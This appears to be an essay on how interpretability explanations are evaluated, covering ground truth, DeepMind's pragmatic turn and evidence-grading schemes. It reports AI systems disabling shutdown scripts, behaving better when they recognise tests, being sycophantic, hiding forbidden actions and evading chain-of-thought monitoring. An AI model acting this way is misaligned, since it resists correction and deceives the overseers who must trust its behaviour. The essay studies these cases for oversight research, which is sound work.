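Some explanations differ without contradicting each other. We can correctly describe the hand-built XOR network by its arithmetic, as an OR gate and an AND gate, or as two neurons that jointly represent whether the inputs differ. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) states formally that an interpretation depends on a chosen level of abstraction. Changing the level therefore gives a different interpretation, and every circuit is trivially an interpretation of itself.

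Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, compare explanations of neural networks with explanations in biology. One account of a brain circuit can treat a neuron's firing as a basic step, while another explains the firing by the opening and closing of ion channels. Neither level is the real mechanism any more than the other, so they object to the idea that a network has one true decomposition.

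A larger sparse autoencoder dictionary often splits one feature into several narrower ones, such as "dog" into separate breeds. Researchers who expect one true list of features treat this as a fault. If several levels of detail are legitimate, the split may only reflect a choice among them. A "dog" feature that is inactive for golden retrievers would still be a fault, even at its own level of detail, because its label implies that it is active for all dogs.

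Differences in level also don't account for the results on logic gates. Méloux and colleagues anticipated this reply and held both the behaviour and the kind of simplification fixed. Two of their explanations conflict if they involve different algorithms for the same behaviour, or locate the same algorithm in different parts of the network. The second kind of conflict is easy to overlook because exact agreement under interventions doesn't by itself show where each variable is represented, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes.

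### Can a false explanation give understanding?

A more exact explanation is not always better, since a model's full list of weights is exact but unreadable. Readable explanations leave things out, and some also include statements that are strictly false.

Methods like LIME explain a complex model with a much simpler one. Critics object that the simple model uses a different algorithm and sometimes makes different predictions, so it rationalises the decision instead of giving the real reason. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, calls this the rationalisation objection and replies that scientific models often misrepresent what they describe and still help people understand it. The ideal gas model, for instance, treats molecules as points that do not attract each other.

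A simple example shows what this defence allows. Suppose a model outputs x², and we want to understand its behaviour near x = 3. The tangent there is 6x − 9. At x = 3.1 the model outputs 9.61 and the tangent gives 9.6, so the tangent predicts the effect of small changes very well, although the model never computes it. At x = 10 the model outputs 100 and the tangent gives only 51, so the tangent is a good explanation only for someone who knows that it applies near x = 3.

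Fleisher's argument refutes the general claim that an explanation must copy a model's algorithm to have any value, but it doesn't show that a particular explanation is good. For example, LIME ranked a harmless feature first for models that researchers had built to decide by race, which is hard to defend as a useful simplification. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, also points out that science has not traditionally demanded strict fidelity to the truth, and aims to separate idealisations from deceptive explanations.

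One way to judge whether a simplification is acceptable is to ask whether the false part affects the answer to the user's question. Ignoring the size of molecules hardly changes the predicted pressure of a thin gas. But an explanation of a loan decision that omits the model's use of race would mislead an applicant who wants to know whether the lender discriminates.

Philosophers disagree about what a model's false parts contribute. Some hold that they only make the model more convenient, and that all the understanding comes from its true parts. Either way, a developer who uses a simplified explanation needs evidence that it gets the relevant part right.

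### Defining what to look for

One person who replied to Rumbelow's "The Ground Truth Problem" agreed that current methods lack a good ground truth, but asked what one would look like. When we call some numbers in a network "a representation of a car", we are matching them to a concept, so a ground truth would need a precise definition of that concept. Toy problems have good ground truths because researchers already have exact definitions of everything involved. Addition on a clock face, where 9 + 5 gives 2, has such a definition.

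Most of what people want to find in a language model has no agreed definition. For example, safety researchers want to know whether a network contains an inner optimiser, a part that itself searches for ways to reach a goal. Two researchers could agree on every activation and the result of every intervention and still disagree about whether a network has one, because they mean different things by "search" or "goal".

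Some apparent disputes about the truth are disputes about definitions. The gradient method and the removal of inputs give different answers for Rumbelow's adding model, but the conflict disappears once someone defines importance. The reply is therefore right that a benchmark for cars or goals would need a definition. But a definition isn't sufficient, since logic gates are exactly defined and Méloux and colleagues still found thousands of conflicting explanations.

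### What can still be shown false

A test can rule out many explanations even when several survive it. For another small XOR network, Méloux and colleagues listed 56 formulas that give the right outputs. Only four of them matched the network's internal values under interventions, so the test ruled out the other 52. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defines the field as the search for explanations that are causal and falsifiable, which means that tests must be able to rule them out.

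The supposed carry in Llama shows that it helps to use more than one kind of test. Further tests can rule out some explanations without ever leaving just one.

Some questions about a model also have a single answer even if its full mechanism has no single correct explanation. Whether a change to an applicant's income would reverse a lending model's decision doesn't depend on how anyone divides the model into parts. In the watermark experiments, a network's accuracy shows that it must use the watermark, whatever circuit is involved. Tests based on known behaviour or known reliance therefore need much weaker assumptions than tests that compare whole mechanisms.

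A compiled network has a known mechanism because its designers chose where to put each step. But an interpretability method might return a coarser description that is also true, such as "whether the inputs differ" in place of an OR gate and an AND gate. A benchmark that accepts only the designers' description would mark this correct explanation wrong. A fairer benchmark would derive predictions from each explanation and mark the explanation wrong when an intervention contradicts those predictions.

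## Should methods be judged by practical results instead?

Someone who has to fix a model or decide whether to release it may not need the one correct explanation of how it works, if one exists. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up its main goal of reverse-engineering whole networks. The team now judges methods by what they achieve on practical tasks, and wants more researchers to do the same. It still thinks ambitious reverse-engineering should be one bet among many.

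### Choosing a goal and a task that tracks it

The team wants the development of artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work, to go well. Researchers can't measure progress towards this directly, so the team recommends working backwards from it:

1. Choose a *North Star*, a more specific goal that would clearly help, such as preventing future models from recognising safety tests.
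2. Choose a proxy task on today's models that tracks this goal and has a measurable result.
3. Try simple methods first, including ones that never look inside the model, and develop a new method only if they fail.

Success on a good proxy task should make researchers more confident that they are getting closer to their larger goal. They can also start from curiosity instead of a task, but the team advises them to set a time limit, often two weeks, and then look for a task that confirms what they found.

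The team uses a case of apparent misbehaviour to illustrate its preference for simple methods. Researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and told it that the system would shut it down before it finished. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. Its chain of thought suggested a conflict between the instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. The researchers tested this explanation by changing the prompt, without examining any activations. When they wrote that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied. The explanation doesn't cover every model, because other researchers found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction.

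Judging methods this way doesn't exclude understanding. The team counts any checkable prediction as a proxy task, for example that a certain intervention will have a certain effect. This puts it close to those who judge explanations by prediction. The team also counts the auditing game with a hidden objective. But it doubts that success there would carry over to real models, because the investigators' data included obviously suspicious documents.

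### What the team learned from sparse autoencoders

The team spent much of 2024 on SAEs, hoping they would provide a readable description of any activation. It measured progress by the trade-off between reconstruction error and sparsity, and found designs that improved it, but didn't know what the improvement meant. A perfect reconstruction would have been informative but was unrealistic, and nobody could say how small the error had to be for any particular use. If explained variance rises from 0.80 to 0.85, for instance, the extra 0.05 might contain the concept that makes a model refuse a request, or it might contain nothing useful.

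In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda doubts that his team learned much in the first half of that year. The team learned more when it began asking what SAEs could be used for. It had predicted that a classifier using a few SAE features would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary probe, but this was mostly false. SAEs also did poorly at removing knowledge from models. Another group found that SAEs seemed better at detecting personal information, except on English text, where they did worse.

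SAEs did better when researchers didn't know what they were looking for. For example, researchers used them to find that models represent whether they can recall facts about a person or thing. Nanda concludes that SAEs are useful for generating hypotheses, but work less well than linear probes and steering when researchers already have a concept in mind and want to detect or change it.

The team learned from these results when to use an SAE, which it had not learned from reconstruction scores. The results are weaker evidence about whether the features are real. A probe trained on labelled examples learns whatever direction best separates those examples, so it could outperform an SAE whose dictionary was entirely correct. The team suitably limited its conclusion to usefulness. It reduced its work on SAEs because they didn't seem useful enough to justify the field's investment in them. Audits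 of the standard SAE scores give a separate reason not to choose between designs by reconstruction error.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the tests it recognised

In the team's main example, Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its 2025 release by putting it in invented situations where it could misbehave. According to Google DeepMind, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0 per cent. But the model had also become much better at recognising tests, so the result might not reflect how it would behave in real use.

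Nanda describes a very simple remedy. Researchers recorded the model's activations for a prompt saying that it was in a test and for one saying that it was talking to a real user. If these activations are a_test and a_real, the difference between them is

v = a_test − a_real.

They then subtracted this direction from the model's activations as it ran, replacing h with h − αv, where α sets the strength of the change. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent.

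Anthropic also suppressed individual features. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, features for "fake or suspicious content" and for "rationalism and AI safety" had grown stronger during training. They were active when the model read emails designed to trick it into blackmail. Suppressing such features made the model mention being tested much less often and, in some cases, misbehave more often.

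Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the model's safety report, gives an example of the model's behavior with its "fake or suspicious content" feature suppressed. The model played along with a scenario in which it managed an industrial operation, and kept putting production first after a doctor reported 47 patients with acute poisoning from contaminated river water.

The Google DeepMind team saw this as a case where interpretability researchers partly repaired a safety test that had stopped working. The researchers did so without reverse-engineering the model, and SAEs did no better than the simple subtraction. The team had expected SAEs to make such a task easier, so the comparison provided evidence that another reconstruction score would not have.

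### What the 8 per cent leaves unexplained

The 8 per cent is the rate of misbehaviour for an altered model in artificial tests. Nobody knows how often the unaltered model would misbehave in comparable real situations, so there is no ground truth to show whether 8 per cent or 0 is closer to the real rate. Anthropic accepts that even a perfect understanding of a model's behaviour in contrived tests would not be enough, and calls for more realistic tests.

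Google DeepMind notes that the subtracted direction could also include concepts related to misalignment, as well as awareness of being tested. Removing it might then cause bad behaviour that the model would never otherwise show. The team doesn't think this happened, but considers it important to check. Subtracting random directions of the same size can show how much misbehaviour comes from simply disturbing the activations. It can't rule out that the original direction mixes the two concepts, because a random direction would be unlikely to contain either.

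Anthropic tested whether the features mattered when nobody interfered with them. Researchers collected ten responses to each of 100 invented prompts that tempted the model to misbehave. They used an earlier version of the model because the final one mentioned being tested too often for the comparison. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the features predicted better than chance which ones were misaligned, but they explained only a small part of the variation in behaviour. One possible reason is that every prompt was a test, so the model's awareness of being tested may have varied little. Still, a large effect from suppressing a feature doesn't show that the feature normally has a large effect.

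Anthropic doesn't know the mechanism either. The model might behave well in order to pass, but Anthropic points out that the results don't require deliberate deception, since recognising a test could simply remind the model of its ethical principles. In that case, reminding it of them might be enough to improve its behaviour, whereas a model that behaves well only to pass tests is dangerous whenever it thinks nobody is checking.

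Sonnet 4.5 still behaved at least about as well as Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1, and usually better, in all of Anthropic's attempts to suppress its awareness of being tested, so that awareness doesn't fully explain the original improvement. The experiments are good evidence that representations of being tested affected the model's behaviour in these scenarios, but they don't establish its true rate of misalignment.

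The effect may also vary between models. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned significantly more often than earlier models that it was being tested, and that its internal representations largely separated tests from real use. This has so far had only modest effects on its behaviour.

### When a proxy task stops tracking its goal

A proxy task can mislead researchers in the same way as a proxy score. In an example from Google DeepMind, a lie detector that only recognises explicit admissions such as "I should lie now" could do very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception.

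Suppose a benchmark contains 100 lies, 90 of which come with an admission in the model's chain of thought. Detector A catches those 90 and no others, so it scores 90 per cent. Detector B catches 70 per cent of the lies with an admission and 70 per cent of those without. A researcher who relies on the benchmark will choose A. If later models stop writing admissions, A will catch none of their lies and B will still catch 70 per cent.

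The team advises researchers to keep looking for ways their task could diverge from the goal, to test methods on different data, and to replace the task when necessary. One critic objects that the advice leaves out when to check, who should do it, and how anyone would notice that a task had stopped tracking its goal. The objection is fair, since a rising score doesn't show whether the task still tracks the goal.

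Changing how researchers build a task can reveal that a score depends on details unrelated to the goal. In Szablewski and colleagues' experiments with planted behaviours, an activation oracle was much less successful when a model had learned a behaviour from another model's responses instead of from direct training. But researchers can only test the changes they think of, and the goal usually concerns future models that nobody can test yet.

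### Success for the wrong reason

Another critic argues that the team combines two standards, whether a method improves a measurable result and whether it shows how the model works. A method can meet one without the other. If both standards apply, the critic expects measurable results to take priority. Methods that examine a model's internals take more resources to use than simple prompting but still have to outperform it, so researchers may end up pursuing the work that outperforms prompting rather than the work that explains the model.

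The critic's example is the natural language autoencoder, which turns activations into short English texts. Its developers acknowledge that it could describe things the activations don't encode. A description of a model as thinking about being tested might help an investigator even if it is false.

Whether practical results are enough depends on what the method is used for. A developer who only wants to stop a certain behaviour can measure whether it stops, and may not need to know why the method works, provided the tests resemble real use. But if a developer uses a method to find out why a model did something, the method has failed if the explanation is wrong. The Sonnet 4.5 case involves both uses. If the subtracted direction did contain concepts related to misalignment, the experiment would still have produced the expected rise in bad behaviour, and the researchers would have drawn the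 wrong conclusion.

A practical result is better evidence for an explanation if nobody used the task to develop the method, though it still doesn't establish the mechanism. The method is then less likely to succeed by exploiting the task. Google DeepMind gives an example in its discussion of the features for known and unknown people and things. Changing these features affected whether a model said that it didn't know an answer. The team points out that there are many ways to find a direction with that effect, so the effect alone would prove little. It considers the result interesting because the search for the features had not involved refusals to answer.

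### Would this standard discourage basic science?

Some researchers worry that people are less likely to make important discoveries if they ask how each project will help. One commenter on the team's post doubts that Newton or Darwin could have predicted how their theories would change the world, let alone planned their work around results expected within ten years. The commenter also complains, more broadly, that much of AI safety research no longer tries to solve the central problem, but considers the team's approach more principled than most. Another researcher replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements, and that these can substantially reduce the risks from AI.

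The team accepts that its approach might miss some breakthroughs, and its members disagree about how much undirected research the field needs. They argue only that the field already does more of it than its value justifies, because many researchers enjoy it. They admit this is hard to measure.

In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues report that the researcher David Bau defends curiosity in a related way, arguing that nobody yet knows which techniques will lead to useful results. Orgad and colleagues agree and don't ask every project to be useful immediately, but they do ask researchers to track what their findings allow people to do.

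Jack Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic did the Sonnet 4.5 work, also gives practical tasks a smaller role. According to Google DeepMind, Lindsey finds them helpful for confirming a result at the end of a project, but not especially helpful during the research, and is wary of focusing on them too much. The team typically starts with an interesting question or an odd behaviour and tries many techniques until it understands what is happening. Google DeepMind considers the team unusually successful, but thinks its success depends partly on good judgement and on choosing important settings that few others have studied.

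The difference matters little for testing explanations, because both teams want a result that could show they are wrong. But researchers who choose a task after making their finding can pick one on which it is bound to succeed, so the result is more convincing if they write down their prediction before running the test.

### From doubts about safety to Anthropic's new priorities

In August 2025, shortly before the Sonnet 4.5 report, it was hard to name a case where interpretability had clearly helped with AI safety. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) defends the field against most criticisms but concedes this one. Earlier that year, OpenAI's GPT-4o had become extremely sycophantic, agreeing with and flattering users far too readily. As far as Potts knew, people noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, found its causes by informal analysis, and fixed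 it by changing the training and the instructions, without needing to identify a circuit in the model.

Potts's replies to other sceptics are more confident:

- To those who think large networks are too complex to understand, Potts replies that they are closed, deterministic systems that people built. They should be easier to study than living things, and biologists haven't given up.
- To those who think engineering needs results rather than theories, Potts compares AI to other practical fields. Structural engineers, for instance, need models of wind.
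- To those who see no improvements from interpretability, Potts cites several. In 2013, researchers used a new attribution method to find a better image classifier, and the discovery of induction heads, which help language models continue repeated patterns, later led to better designs for another type of network.
- To those who expect simple methods with more computing power to win anyway, Potts answers that analysis can help to find methods that scale. Studies of how transformers represent word order contributed to the much longer texts that language models can now process.

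These examples show that studying networks can help people build better ones. They are weaker evidence for particular interpretability methods, because Potts counts informal analysis and trial and error as "interpretability". A better model also doesn't prove that the explanation behind it was right. Potts would rely mainly on large-scale adversarial testing of behaviour to assess a model's risk today, while investing in interpretability for when such tests begin to fail.

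In December 2026, Anthropic announced that its interpretability team had shifted its focus from fully understanding networks to research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Anthropic now has evidence that tests based on what models write are becoming less reliable. Lindsey explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has similarly reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

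Another reason for the change is that AI systems have caused incidents, including cyberattacks on real people and systems and attempts to hide forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted and which parts of the situation influenced it. Lindsey's team now prioritises detecting misbehaviour that models don't mention and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues basic research on how models think and generalise.

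The two companies' teams have moved in the same direction for somewhat different reasons. Google DeepMind's team emphasised that complete reverse-engineering remained far out of reach and that simple methods often worked. Anthropic's team emphasises an urgent need that reading the chain of thought, one of the simplest methods, may no longer meet. Neither change shows that reverse-engineering is impossible. Anthropic's change also makes it more important to test the tools on cases with known answers, because investigators usually have no other way to check an account of reasoning that a model hasn't written out.

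### Requiring explanations to be useful and correct

Orgad and colleagues propose judging interpretability by the decisions it makes possible, but keep correctness as a separate requirement. They count an action only if people would not have taken it without the explanation. They also object to comparing interpretability methods only with each other. Researchers who use SAE features to make a model refuse harmful requests, for instance, should check whether a better prompt or a little extra training works as well. In a recent benchmark, prompting and extra training often controlled language models better than interpretability methods did.

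They recommend testing correctness by changing the components that an explanation identifies and checking that the predicted behaviour changes while unrelated behaviour doesn't. For example, if an explanation identifies the part of a model that compares two items during sorting, changing that part should make the model swap those items in its output. This test is stricter than checking whether the model became more useful, and a method is less likely to pass it for the wrong reason. Passing doesn't guarantee that the explanation is unique, since rival circuits can pass intervention tests too.

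Lee and colleagues set out three requirements for claims and connect each with a use. A claim is falsifiable if a targeted test could prove it wrong, and developers need this to fix a known fault. It is reproducible if researchers find the same mechanism on repeated runs and slightly different data, and they need this to look for faulty reasoning behind correct answers. It is predictive if researchers can use it to work out what will happen in new situations, and they need this to anticipate failures.

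They grade four kinds of method in the table, including concept bottleneck models. These models first predict concepts chosen by experts, such as signs of arthritis in an X-ray, and then use only those concepts to make a decision.

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | maybe | no | maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | yes | maybe | no |
| Attention weights | no | no | no |
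| Probes | maybe | yes | maybe |

No method meets all three requirements. The grades come from the researchers' reading of earlier work, not a new experiment, and many of them are "maybe", which makes them hard to use for choosing a method. One earlier study gives some specific support for the low SAE grade. It used chat conversations to find a feature for refusing requests, but the feature didn't carry over when the model processed ordinary web text.

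The requirements are more useful for judging individual claims. One claim is that suppressing a certain direction makes Sonnet 4.5 misbehave more often in a given set of tests. This is falsifiable, and other researchers with access to the model could try to reproduce the result. Another claim is that awareness of testing explains most of the model's good behaviour. If that is true, awareness and good behaviour should vary together when nobody intervenes. Anthropic found only a weak relationship between them, so this claim has much less support.

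### Five tiers of evidence

Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, propose a more detailed scheme called TRUST. It grades a method as used for a particular purpose, and asks for stronger outside evidence at each tier:

1. The model is accurate, the explanation describes it faithfully, and the information is relevant to the person using it.
2. Independent experts can review the explanations efficiently. Ideally, they don't know which findings the method ranked highly, and some of the findings they see are random.
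3. Explanations stay stable under small changes to the data and mean the same thing to different users.
4. The method works on dozens of varied datasets, including realistic artificial ones where researchers know the right answer.
5. The explanations lead to new predictions about the world, and experiments confirm them.

Ground truth therefore forms only part of the fourth tier, and practical success comes last. Sanchez and Yu grade four methods:

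| What the tier tests | iRF | CD-T | SPEX | GCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Accuracy, faithfulness and relevance | robust | partial | partial | partial |
| 2. Expert review | partial | partial | partial | partial |
| 3. Stability and shared meaning | robust | partial | unaddressed | partial |
| 4. Range of datasets | partial | partial | partial | partial |
| 5. Confirmed new predictions | robust | unaddressed | unaddressed | robust |

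The iterative random forest (iRF) gets the highest grades. It trains many decision trees and looks for combinations of features that repeatedly appear on the same path through a tree. In a study of inherited heart disease, it suggested five genes or gene interactions for testing, and laboratory experiments confirmed four of them. In a study of fruit flies, 16 of the 20 pairwise interactions it ranked highly matched experiments already in the literature. These matches are useful support, but they are weaker evidence than a new prediction that later comes true.

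CD-T finds groups of attention heads in language models. Sanchez and Yu describe its use on a model that grades prostate cancer from written reports. Urologists found that the highlighted words were medically relevant, but it is unclear whether they could connect a group of attention heads with a medical reason. SPEX finds groups of words that jointly affect a language model's answer. Its explanations predicted the effects of hiding words better than those from methods that score each word separately, but the groups can be hard for researchers to interpret.

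The grades warrant some caution because Yu helped to develop all four methods, and because the method with the best grades explains random forests, whose decision rules are much easier to read than a neural network's weights.

The fifth tier raises a more basic problem for anyone who wants to know why a model made a decision, because a method could find a real pattern in the data that the model ignored. The experiments on heart disease show that the suggested gene interactions exist in biology, but not that the model relied on them. GCT, another example, uses a language model to summarise what seems to activate a region of the brain, according to a model trained on brain scans, and then generates stories to test the summary on people. Sanchez and Yu grade it as robust on the fifth tier because of these experiments, but only partial on the first, because the summary may oversimplify what the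 trained model learned or include things it didn't learn. A confirmed hypothesis may satisfy a scientist studying the brain, but someone auditing the trained model would still need to test whether the explanation describes that model.
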